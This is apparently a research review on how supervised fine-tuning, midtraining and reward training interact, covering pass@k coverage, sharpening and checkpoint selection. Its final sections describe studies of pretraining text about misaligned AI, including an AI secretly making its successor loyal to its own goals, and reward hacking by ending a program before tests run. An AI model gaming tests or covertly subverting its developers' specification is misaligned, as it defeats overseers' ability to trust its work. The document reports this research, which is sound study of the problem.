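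The researchers tested three levels of novelty. The easiest questions used chains of relations that had appeared in training, but with different people. The next level combined familiar relations in new chains. The hardest used at least one relation that no training question had included.

One version of Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on remembering facts and on reading them from the prompt, always as separate tasks, while another was fine-tuned directly on the combined task.

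| Supervised training | Familiar chains | New chains | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| The combined task | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

(The paper gives the last figure as 7.8% elsewhere.) GRPO on the combined task then greatly improved the version with separate skills, which kept its lead over its own starting checkpoint up to $k=512$. The version that had practised the combined task gained little, and its starting checkpoint caught up with it by $k=32$.

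Both skills were necessary, since models with only one generalised poorly after the same reward training. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 10% or 20% of the combined data, which gave them about the same starting score as the model with separate skills. Reward training barely improved these models, while it nearly doubled the other model's score. A model's starting success rate therefore doesn't fully predict how much it will gain from reward training.

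Reward training also changed the separate-skills model's mistakes. Before it, 86% of the model's persistent errors involved facts in the prompt, and the first error came on average 18.5% of the way through the chain. Afterwards, only 30% of persistent errors involved facts in the prompt, and the first error came on average 71.8% of the way through. The model had become much better at using the prompt and now failed mainly when recalling memorized facts late in the chain.

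Cheng and colleagues conclude that reward training created a way of reasoning that the supervised model lacked. The reward-trained model's lead at $k=512$ is good evidence that it could solve more questions within 512 attempts. The lead is weaker evidence for an entirely new mechanism, because the supervised model already answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions on its first attempt. The supervised model could already combine the skills in some cases, and reward training may have extended that ability to many more.

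### Reward training before SFT

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues proposed that SFT, rather than reward training, leads to sharpening. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them high-quality maths, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they ran GRPO directly, SFT alone, and SFT followed by GRPO, all on the same questions. In the main comparison, SFT used one worked solution per question, while GRPO's reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

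Reward training worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reward training alone gave a higher pass@1 than SFT alone and about the same as SFT followed by reward training.

Reward training after SFT produced sharpening, raising pass@1 but slightly lowering pass@32. It raised both when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after SFT the model has already seen solutions to the same questions, so reward training puts less pressure on it to discover others.

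At 10 billion tokens and beyond, direct reward training ended with about the same pass@32 as SFT alone and as SFT followed by reward training. SFT supplied most of the increase in coverage in the two-stage route, while reward training did so in the direct route. Whether reward training "expands" or "sharpens" a model therefore depends partly on how much coverage the model already had when that stage began.

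SFT lowered performance on six benchmarks outside maths by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct reward training left those scores almost unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues had found the same contrast in released instruct models, as had Chen, Razin and colleagues. This result extends the finding to base models, at least at this small scale.

There are several reasons not to generalise from the main result:

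- **Failed runs.** At some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, whether training worked depended on the random seed. The reported curves show the successful seeds. In one failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run, but the validation reward stayed at the 10% that a model could earn by formatting its answer correctly. Pass@32 got worse.
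- **Harder problems.** On MATH, direct reward training stayed behind SFT followed by reward training throughout pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model started higher but didn't gain more from reward training. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining narrowed the gap and let direct reward training match SFT alone.
- **More demonstrations.** The data set has about 23 worked solutions per question. When SFT used all of them, it beat both kinds of reward training on pass@8 and pass@32 without any reward stage. Adding reward training then gave the best pass@1.
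- **Small $k$.** The tests stop at $k=32$, while Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. A model can gain at $k=32$ and still lose at $k=256$.

The claim that sharpening occurs only after SFT also conflicts with other evidence. Yue and colleagues' maths runs started directly from base models and produced crossing curves. The Qwen models among them may have had something close to SFT during pretraining, but that explanation is harder to apply to Llama 3.1, which was much less ready to solve maths problems. Zhao and colleagues' models had no separate SFT stage either, yet their pass@64 fell slightly. Their pretraining did include millions of question-and-answer pairs, so this result may support a broader version of the hypothesis, that reward training sharpens most when a model has already seen many solutions to similar problems, regardless of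 which training stage supplied them.

Bansal and colleagues also trained on both objectives at once. At each step, they computed two updates from the same weights, one from the policy's own scored attempts and one from demonstrations, and applied their average. Each objective had its own optimiser, so the size of one set of gradients didn't affect the scaling of the other. With one demonstration per question, this method had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint and kept the base model's general abilities. Its pass@1 was lower than that of direct reward training or SFT, so it gave up some reliability for greater coverage.

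### Components are not enough

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring two things before reward training: whether the model ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each component of the solution when given that component as a separate task. If it can do both, reward training can amplify what already works. If it can only carry out the separate components, the difficulty lies in combining them. If it can do neither, it probably needs more supervised training first.

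Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. *F* moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. *G* adds three to the first digit, so 48213 becomes 78213 (a 9 becomes a 2). Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both, and the model earned a reward only if every step was right. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after GRPO. The post-GRPO figures are averages over three runs.

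| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| *F*, then 300 combined examples | 3.3 → 37.6% | 2.0 → 24.2% | 9.3 → 55.1% |
| *F* and *G* separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0% | 0 → 0 |
| *F* and *G*, then 100 combined examples | 18.0 → 48.2% | 63.3 → 99.1% | 7.3 → 32.2% |
| *F* and *G*, then 300 combined examples | 89.3 → 100% | 98.7 → 99.8% | 53.3 → 97.1% |

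All three models learned to perform *F* and *G* almost perfectly when Qu taught them separately. Gemma then learned to combine them from rewards alone, but neither Qwen model did. Gemma had solved none of the test problems before this training, but a later check found that it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for reward training to begin, though someone who looked only at the test score would have thought the ability was entirely new.

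These results qualify Cheng and colleagues' condition. Cheng's model with separate skills already answered many combined questions, so its rewards were never as sparse as those of Qu's Qwen models. Mastering the component skills doesn't guarantee that a model will have early successes, though it may help the model generalise from them.

The second row of the table is hard to explain within Qu's own framework. After 300 combined examples, models that had never practised *G* separately failed almost every isolated test of it, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. Reward training then made those solutions far more common. Testing a component on its own can therefore miss a skill that the model can use only as part of a complete solution. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that component tests predict anything beyond what complete solutions already reveal.

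The same data show that one run can both expand a model's coverage and narrow its behaviour. With *F*, *G* and 100 combined examples, Qwen3's pass@64 rose from 18.0% to 48.2%. Its pass@1 rose from 6.4% to 45.2%, so the other 63 attempts added only 3 points after training, compared with 11.6 before.

### Changing what the reward measures

Ordinary reward training counts an increase from 90% to 100% on an easy problem as much as an increase from 0% to 10% on a hard one, and the easy improvement is usually quicker to find. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, examined what happens when developers train for pass@k instead, with a KL penalty. If the policy's success rate on a problem is $p$, the derivative of pass@k is

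$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

They proved that the best policy for this objective is the same as the best policy for ordinary reward training if each problem has its own penalty coefficient,

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}},$$

where $p^*$ is the best policy's success rate on that problem. With $k=4$, the penalty is 250 times stronger than $\beta$ on a problem where $p^*$ is 90%, and about a third of $\beta$ where $p^*$ is 10%.

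Pass@4 training can have a very different optimum from ordinary training. With $\beta=0.1$, if the starting policy solves a problem once in 30 attempts, the optimal policy solves it 99.9% of the time under ordinary training but only 55% under pass@4 training, because at that rate at least one of four attempts already succeeds 96% of the time. If the starting policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the optimal policy solves it 2% of the time under ordinary training and 31% under pass@4 training, though a real run might never reach either rate.

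Matrenok and colleagues used this result to adapt existing algorithms. They sampled 30 answers to each training problem from the starting model to estimate its success rate, then used that rate to set the strength of the reward or penalty. Training then needed only one new answer per problem at each step. They trained an SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 and the base version of Qwen3-4B on MATH, then tested them on the 2026 AIME, which is newer than both models.

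With ordinary training, the gain over the starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew, for both the base model and the SFT checkpoint. Training for $k=2$ or $k=4$ usually gave a smaller gain than ordinary training at pass@1 but a larger one with more attempts. The pattern was similar on difficult programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests a program passed.

So at least some sharpening comes from training for success on a single attempt, and developers can reduce it by choosing another objective. The experiment is also a newer example of ordinary training from a base model favouring small $k$, although Qwen's pretraining data is again a reason for some doubt. Matrenok and colleagues don't claim that better results at large $k$ prove a model has found strategies outside its original distribution.

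### What counts as new

A useful definition of a new ability has to limit the number of attempts, such as to 256 at stated sampling settings. Without a limit, no training could add a new solution, because a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero until a sampler discards the unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero's training would count only as sharpening the random play it started from.

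Even when people agree on a sampling budget and accept the same measurements, they can describe the results differently. Cheng and colleagues treat a reliable way of combining two familiar skills as a new ability. A follower of Yue and colleagues could reply that the starting model sometimes combined them already, so training only made the combination common. Qu's Gemma run can be described either way. More sampling would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether turning a very rare success into a usual one counts as learning something new. The change in reliability matters in either case to a developer who can run only a few attempts per question.

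Other disagreements depend on evidence that researchers still need to collect, including how much sharpening earlier SFT causes and whether prolonged training can reverse a loss of coverage. To answer the first question, they need to apply reward training to a base model with documented pretraining data and to two SFT checkpoints, one trained on solutions to the reward stage's questions and one trained only on solutions to other questions. With every seed reported and $k$ in the hundreds, this comparison would test whether familiarity with the questions explains any difference in sharpening. To answer the second, they need the same measurements over a much longer run, with a repeated sample from the model before reward training to separate real changes from chance.

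## Training the first stage so that the second works better

A reinforcement learning run can take days, so developers usually choose its starting checkpoint by a quicker measure, the score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In some companies, separate teams run SFT and reinforcement learning, and each tries to improve its own score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the checkpoint with the highest score after SFT also scores highest after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using SFT and then reinforcement learning with GRPO, and averaged each model's results over seven mathematics benchmarks.

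The starting models were the released instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, and the base version of Qwen3 4B. The demonstrations were worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model.

### When a better first score gives a worse final one

In one set of Llama runs, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. Models that scored higher after SFT tended to score higher after reinforcement learning too, but there were many exceptions, which followed two patterns.

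One pattern came from repeating the same demonstrations. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for up to four passes over the data, but its final score stopped improving after two. Eight passes gave a better first score than two and a visibly worse final one. In a comparison on MATH-500, Llama models trained on varied, unrepeated examples were 5 points behind after SFT and about 6 points ahead after reinforcement learning. (Some of the runs with repeated data also used a higher learning rate, so repetition may not account for the whole difference.)

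Kang and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting, which leaves the model less to explore. Suppose a kind of equation can be solved by either factoring or completing the square, but the SFT examples nearly always factor. After two passes over the examples, the model factors 90% of the time, and after eight it factors 99.9% of the time. On a benchmark where factoring usually works, the extra passes raise the score. But when a problem can only be solved by completing the square, a group of 16 answers from the two-pass model has an 81% chance of including at least one attempt at it. After eight passes the chance is only 1.6%, so GRPO rarely has such an attempt to reinforce.

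Some repetition can help. In most of the experiments, two passes over a set of examples worked better than one pass over twice as many unique examples, whether performance was measured before or after reinforcement learning. A single pass may not be enough for the model to learn the methods.

The other pattern appeared in models trained only on the shortest solutions, which improved quickly during SFT but finished well below models trained on a random selection. Short solutions are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already writes. They probably also leave out much of what reinforcement learning could later build on, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. In one comparison with Qwen, every selection of examples raised the score after SFT, but only the two that included the longest solutions led to a better final score than reinforcement learning without SFT.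 The others scored below it.

### Held-out loss and pass@64

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that would identify a poor starting point before reinforcement learning begins. One is the loss on demonstrations kept out of training. In the equation example, if half of the held-out solutions factor and half complete the square, the average loss at the point where the methods diverge is 1.20 after two passes and 3.45 after eight, because by then the model assigns very low probability to half of the solutions. The benchmark score rises over the same period, so the problem shows only in the loss.

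The other measurement is pass@64, which they estimated from 256 answers to each problem. If $c$ of $n$ answers are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A problem that the model solves in two of 256 attempts scores 0.8% on single-attempt accuracy but 44% on pass@64. Pass@64 therefore gives much more weight to the occasional successes that GRPO needs.

The table shows how well each measurement ranked the checkpoints. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the measurement put them in exactly the order in which they finished.

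| What varied in SFT | Model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | Not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | Not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is useful for comparing checkpoints only if they were trained on the same kind of data. If one data set has terse solutions and another has chatty ones, the difference in loss partly reflects writing style. Pass@64 doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the answers.

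These correlations are strong, but each rests on only 10 to 17 SFT models, and predicting the final score was harder than predicting the order. For Mistral with varying amounts of data, pass@64 explained 57% of the variation on average, though this varied widely with the models used to fit the prediction. The researchers also repeated reinforcement learning at least four times for each recipe and reported the best result, so a developer who runs it only once might see a less orderly pattern. The study covers only mathematics and GRPO.

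### One pass or several

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) found a similar effect in a model that navigates software. The model had to reach a particular screen in a simulated app, whose screens form a tree, by clicking on unfamiliar icons. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a released model that can read images, one to five passes of SFT, then ran GRPO from each checkpoint. The reward scored each click separately on its type, position, intended target and format. The checkpoint from the first pass started with the lowest reward, but it learned faster than the others and levelled off at the highest reward. The researchers suggest that it still behaved in more varied ways and could adapt more easily.

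More supervised training had the opposite effect in Qu's digit-string experiments, where all three models finished with a higher pass@64 after 300 combined examples than after 100.

The two experiments differ in what the extra training contained. Qu added new examples of the same task that the reward stage would use, at a point when the models rarely succeeded. In the navigation study, the extra passes repeated old examples, and the reward stage used different branches of the app, so the extra practice could strengthen routes that were no use there. The navigation model also received partial credit for each click, so it could start learning without first producing long correct sequences. Extra demonstrations seem most useful while the model succeeds too rarely to learn from rewards, and repetition seems to do most harm after that point. This would also fit Mistral's results, where two passes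 were enough.

The navigation result is weaker evidence than it might look, because it compares rewards on the training tasks instead of success on unseen screens.

### Keeping actions that the demonstrations happened to miss

A developer can also change what the first stage learns from the same demonstrations. Wagenmaker and colleagues began by defining *demonstrator action coverage*. A policy $\pi$ has coverage $\gamma$ if, for every action in every state and at every step,

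$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the demonstrator. If operators use some grip 20% of the time and $\gamma=0.1$, the clone uses it at least 2% of the time. The clone may therefore need up to $1/\gamma$ times as many attempts as an operator to produce a given action. This is stricter than the coverage profile, which tolerates failures on a small share of responses. A single missing action in one state makes $\gamma$ zero.

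Suppose the block gets stuck against the edge of the tray in only 20 demonstrations, and operators tilt the gripper in 5% of such cases. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 shows a tilt. In that case, a tabular clone would give the tilt a probability of zero, because it copies the observed frequencies. It would never try tilting, however many attempts it made, so it could not learn whether tilting works. A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be so low that the effect is the same.

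Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that this can prevent the second stage from matching the demonstrator. In their worst case, with fewer than $1/(20\varepsilon)$ demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy restricted to the clone's actions comes within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's expected reward. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the result applies when there are fewer than 50 demonstrations.

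Making the clone act at random now and then has two drawbacks as a remedy. Most of the random actions will come in states where the clone would otherwise have acted correctly, and even a 1% rate will put at least one random action in 63% of attempts at a 100-step task. Also, if the noise is weak enough to preserve the clone's performance guarantee, the $\gamma$ it guarantees shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows.

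#### The posterior

*Posterior behavioural cloning* adds variety only where the demonstrations leave doubt. Instead of copying the observed frequencies, it averages over all the demonstrators who could have produced the data, giving more weight to those who fit it better. If every possible demonstrator is equally likely at the start, the average for a state that appears in the data is

$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A},$$

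where $n$ counts how often the state or the action occurred and $A$ is the number of possible actions. This is the add-one rule from *Demonstration-Regularized RL*. If there are four possible grips and none of the 20 examples includes a tilt, the tilt gets 1/24, or 4.2%. If there are 2,000 examples and still no tilt, it gets only 0.05%.

The final policy mixes the posterior with the ordinary clone. In a task with $T$ steps and $N$ demonstrations, the posterior's share of the mixture is $1/\max(A,\,T,\,\log(TN))$, or 1% in this example. Ignoring a small correction, the tilt's probability is then about 0.04%, or 1/120 of the operators' 5%. A robot would need thousands of visits to that state to try the tilt often, but it could at least discover it.

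This mixing keeps the same performance guarantee as cloning, up to a constant factor, because it adds variety mainly in states where the clone might have been wrong anyway. Ignoring logarithms, the mixture has a $\gamma$ of about $1/(A+T)$ for actions that the demonstrator uses fairly rarely. No method with the same performance guarantee can guarantee a $\gamma$ much higher than $1/A$. The mixture is close to the best possible when a task has no more steps than actions, but with four grips and 100 steps the theory allows for a better method.

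#### From counts to continuous movements

A real robot arm moves continuously and never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits to each state would not help. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train an ensemble of networks to predict the operator's action, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations. The networks' predictions differ more in unfamiliar states, and the spread of these predictions determines how much random noise the researchers add to each demonstrated action.

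They then train a *diffusion policy* to imitate these altered actions. This kind of policy produces an action by gradually refining random noise, so it can represent a wide or narrow range of movements. In a simple case where an operator's actions and the prior for the average action both have a variance of 1, the added noise should in theory have a variance of 0.2 after four demonstrations and 0.01 after 99. The procedure uses ordinary supervised training and needs no rewards.

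#### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The table shows success rates in simulation before and after best-of-N sampling with a learned value function, which the researchers trained on 2,000 attempts by each policy. Lift, Can and Square are object-handling tasks, each with its own policy, while a single policy learned all 16 kitchen tasks.

| Task | Ordinary clone | Clone with the same noise everywhere | Posterior clone |
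|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 71.0 → 68.1 | 68.0 → 76.1 | 69.7 → 81.3 |
| Can | 43.1 → 76.9 | 42.3 → 82.4 | 44.7 → 84.5 |
| Square | 17.9 → 54.4 | 17.8 → 54.2 | 18.1 → 56.8 |
| 16 kitchen tasks | 22.2 → 36.3 | 20.9 → 47.6 | 23.5 → 63.4 |

The three kinds of clone started with similar success rates, so testing them before the second stage would have given little reason to prefer one. On the kitchen tasks, the posterior clone finished 27 points above the ordinary one. On Can, noise of the same strength everywhere gave most of the benefit. The method also helped a policy-gradient algorithm, which updates the model's weights, to reach 75% success on Square in about half as many attempts.

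A varied policy could help by making the attempts more informative or by offering better actions to choose from. To separate these effects on Lift, the researchers used different policies for the attempts and the final test. The success rate was 82.7% when the ordinary clone made the attempts and the posterior clone supplied the final actions, and 29.4% when the roles were reversed. So the benefit came from the wider choice of actions at the end, at least for best-of-N sampling. The same test can't separate the two effects in methods that update the policy, because they train it on its own attempts.

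A test on a real robot arm used ten demonstrations of putting an ear of corn in a pot. After 100 attempts and the same value-based selection, the ordinary clone improved from 3 successes in 20 tests to 5, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. When the arm had to pick up a banana instead, which nobody had demonstrated, the ordinary clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. With so few tests, the final gap on the banana task could plausibly be due to chance, though the posterior clone also did better in the simulations.

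Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that good coverage of a demonstrator's actions doesn't guarantee efficient learning. They also leave open whether posterior cloning would help language models.

### Gentler supervised training for language models

Language models start SFT with extensive knowledge from pretraining, so the main danger is that copying the demonstrations erases some of that knowledge, more than that the demonstrations omit something. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) try to limit this forgetting by changing how much each token counts in the SFT loss.

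Standard SFT gives every token a weight of 1, even when the model assigns it a very low probability. An earlier method called *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the probability $p$ that the current model gives it. This scales the gradient of the log-probability to $p\,\nabla\log p=\nabla p$, so unlikely tokens no longer cause large updates. If the model gives one demonstrated token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.01, the first token's loss gets 90 times the weight of the second's.

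However, these weights change during training. Tokens the model already favoured become more likely, which increases their weights, while the weights of the rest keep shrinking. In tests on medical text, DFT pushed the highest initial token probabilities close to one and the lowest towards zero.

PriFT computes the weights once, from a frozen copy of the model made before SFT. One version uses the frozen model's probability as the weight. The other adds up the probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the demonstrated one, and keeps the demonstrated token if the total is at least half. Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A demonstrated token with a probability of 0.3 has a total of 0.6 and is kept, whereas one with a probability of 0.2 has a total of 0.3 and is dropped. Every token kept gets the same weight, so this version doesn't favour easy words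 as strongly as the first does. Either version adds about 17% to the computation for two passes of SFT.

Wang and colleagues then ran the same reinforcement learning from checkpoints trained in each way, using DAPO, a method related to GRPO. The table gives average scores, in percent, on five maths benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning.

| SFT method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, one attempt | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, pass@16 | Qwen3 8B base, one attempt | Qwen3 8B base, pass@16 |
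|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 17.8 → 32.2 | 50.3 → 61.6 | 23.2 → 42.7 | 55.0 → 70.2 |
| DFT | 31.4 → 35.2 | 54.2 → 59.1 | 36.4 → 39.6 | 57.4 → 59.4 |
| PriFT, probability | 31.4 → 38.6 | 63.7 → 66.0 | 36.7 → 46.2 | 63.8 → 70.2 |
| PriFT, threshold | 32.7 → 39.0 | 64.5 → 67.2 | 39.2 → 47.7 | 65.6 → 67.6 |

The most informative comparison is between DFT and the probability version of PriFT, which apply the same weighting rule to probabilities from different sources. Their single-attempt scores after SFT were almost equal in both models, but PriFT's pass@16 was 6 to 10 points higher. Reinforcement learning then raised PriFT's single-attempt score about twice as much as DFT's in the smaller model, and almost three times as much in the larger one. This is what Kang and colleagues' results would predict.

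Standard SFT fits this pattern less well. Its Qwen3 checkpoint was the worst of the four by both measures, yet it overtook DFT during reinforcement learning. Perhaps 16 attempts are too few to show what a model can recover. Standard SFT also gained more than any other method on both models, because it started so low. It still finished behind both versions of PriFT when scored on a single attempt.

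The table has no run that applies reinforcement learning without SFT first. Before SFT, Qwen3 scored 29.9% on a single attempt and 66.4% at pass@16, and standard SFT lowered both scores. SFT also often hurt Qwen in Kang and colleagues' experiments, so I wouldn't assume that even the best SFT method here beats reinforcement learning from the original model.

 

### Midtraining

Preparation can start before SFT with *midtraining*, which continues next-token training of a base model on a more targeted mixture of text, often hundreds of billions of tokens. Qu argues that developers should choose this text for the skills that reward training will need, not only for how much it raises benchmark scores before that training.

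*PRISM* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without midtraining in six model families. Midtraining followed by reinforcement learning raised the average over six benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Midtraining accounted for 14 to 18 points of the gain and reinforcement learning for another 8 to 12. Without midtraining, reinforcement learning was much less effective, and most models stayed near zero on AIME problems.

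The advantage may not show in the training reward. In *MidTool* (2026), which trained models to use software tools, midtrained models learned faster at the start of reinforcement learning, but models without midtraining nearly caught up on the training tasks. The midtrained models still scored clearly higher on three outside benchmarks. The navigation study ranked SFT checkpoints by training reward, so it could have missed such a difference.

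Midtraining might help by giving the model more methods to try. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) midtrained a model on its own solutions, written with different strategies. Average pass@64 after reinforcement learning was 48.1% with 16 strategies and 47.6% with 64, compared with 44.2% without midtraining. The researchers suspect that 64 strategies were too many for groups of 16 answers, since each group could contain only a fraction of them.

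Midtraining might also help progress on easy problems carry over to hard ones. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that the gradients from hard maths problems were more similar to those from other problems in two midtrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B than in the original. When two problems have similar gradients, an update that helps with one tends to help with the other, but this measurement alone doesn't show that midtraining made the hard problems learnable.

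#### A recipe for coding agents

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, October 2026) described how NVIDIA prepares models to work as coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps. About 41% of the midtraining text came from proposed code changes and the discussions around them, 20% from whole code repositories, and 20% from the original pretraining data, to limit forgetting. Records of agents at work made up only 10%. These records resemble SFT data, and the team worried that too many would act like a very long SFT stage and leave less for reinforcement learning to improve.

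Midtraining a 30-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens before SFT raised the share of real software issues it solved on SWE-bench Verified from 60.7% to 64.5%, and on a multilingual version from 55.8% to 62.8%, compared with giving the original model the same SFT. In a larger model, midtraining raised the score on DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, from 11.7% to 15.7%, but scores on two of the other four benchmarks fell slightly.

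The agent records mattered more than their share of the mixture suggests. In an earlier run with 100 billion tokens, midtraining without them added less than one point on SWE-bench Verified after full SFT, compared with 3.8 points for the full mixture. Including the outputs of the agents' tools in the loss, along with the agents' own actions, lowered the score by about 10 points.

Tests on the base model didn't track performance after SFT closely enough to choose between midtraining recipes. Midtraining did improve scores on these tests, and on one that required the model to work out a file's final contents from its edit history, exact answers rose from 0% to 26.8%. A short SFT run, with a third of the usual tokens, gave a more direct indication of performance after full SFT.

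There is little evidence about the reinforcement learning stage. Singhal and colleagues ran 20 steps of GRPO from one midtrained and one ordinary checkpoint, both after full SFT, with a single random seed. On SWE-bench Verified, the midtrained model fell from 63.2% to 63.0% and the other from 61.2% to 60.4%. They caution that 20 steps are too few to measure a gain, so the runs show only that the midtrained model stayed ahead early in reinforcement learning.

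The choice of prompts would also have made a larger gain hard to see. The team kept only prompts that both models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This made the comparison fair, but it removed any prompt that only the midtrained model could solve, and better coverage would help most on those prompts.

### Choosing a checkpoint before paying for reinforcement learning

The following procedure extends the one that Kang and colleagues recommend:

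1. Save several candidates, including the model before SFT and checkpoints from different numbers of passes. If the choice of demonstrations is open, include a set with long and varied solutions.
2. Among checkpoints trained on the same data, discard any that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another. Don't compare losses across different data sets.
3. Measure pass@64 for the rest, with the prompt template and temperature that reinforcement learning will use. For 500 problems and 256 answers to each, this takes 128,000 answers, about as many as 63 GRPO steps with 128 prompts and groups of 16. Prefer the checkpoint with the highest result.
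4. Sample one group of answers to each of a few hundred training prompts, and count the groups that contain both successes and failures. If there are very few because the model nearly always fails, add demonstrations of the missing skills or start with easier problems.
5. If the leading candidates are close, run reinforcement learning from two or three of them and compare the results on held-out tasks. Let the runs go well past the early steps, since the checkpoint that improves fastest at first may not finish highest.

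## Values and habits carried over from the first stage

Pass@64 measures how often a checkpoint can succeed, but not how it does so. Suppose two models each pass a set of programming tests half the time. One passes by writing working programs, while the other often passes by making the program exit before the tests run. A reward for passing gives both the same score, so it strengthens whichever habit the model already has. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues observed that reward training selected among answer formats learned in pretraining. Cohen and colleagues warned that it can amplify an imitator's rare mistakes. Reward training may also strengthen the motives and values a model already has.

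### Text about AI in pretraining

Pretraining data contains many descriptions of AI systems, including stories about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch to test whether such text affects a model's behaviour.

One version used ordinary data. For another, the researchers replaced documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human characters, about 9% of the pretraining text, with other documents. The remaining two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems took harmful actions in one set of synthetic documents and behaved well in the other.

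The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the first system's goals. The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these questions and held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

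| Pretraining data | Questions used for the documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to situations that the documents didn't cover.

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. This 25-point gap is about 70% of the original 36 points, although the change of prompt makes the comparison rough. Post-training didn't improve the model with good examples, and generally made it slightly worse. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in post-training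 were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking.

The model trained on more text about harmful AI behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model. If models simply adopted the behaviour described in their training text, it should have behaved worst. Tice and colleagues suggest that more early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in later training. If so, a base model's answers to such questions are a poor guide to its behaviour after post-training.

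Developers may not need to repeat pretraining to get the benefit. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many were spread throughout.

These experiments had no reinforcement learning stage. They also measured choices between two written options, which may not match what a model does when it can act. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) followed up on this work and found less encouraging results. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that midtraining on such documents raised scores in situations similar to those in the documents, but the gains disappeared in more realistic tests and after training for reasoning.

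Documents describing values may work better when combined with examples of the same values. Anthropic midtrained models on 41 million tokens of text about how a model should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on examples of that behaviour. In tests of misbehaviour by AI agents, the combination beat fine-tuning alone at every fine-tuning dataset size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

### When a reward teaches an exploit

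Reward training can also create new misbehaviour. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward through a flaw in how it is measured, without doing the intended task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described its wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first told models how to cheat on programming tests, either through synthetic documents before reinforcement learning or in the system prompt. One exploit was to end the program before any test could fail.

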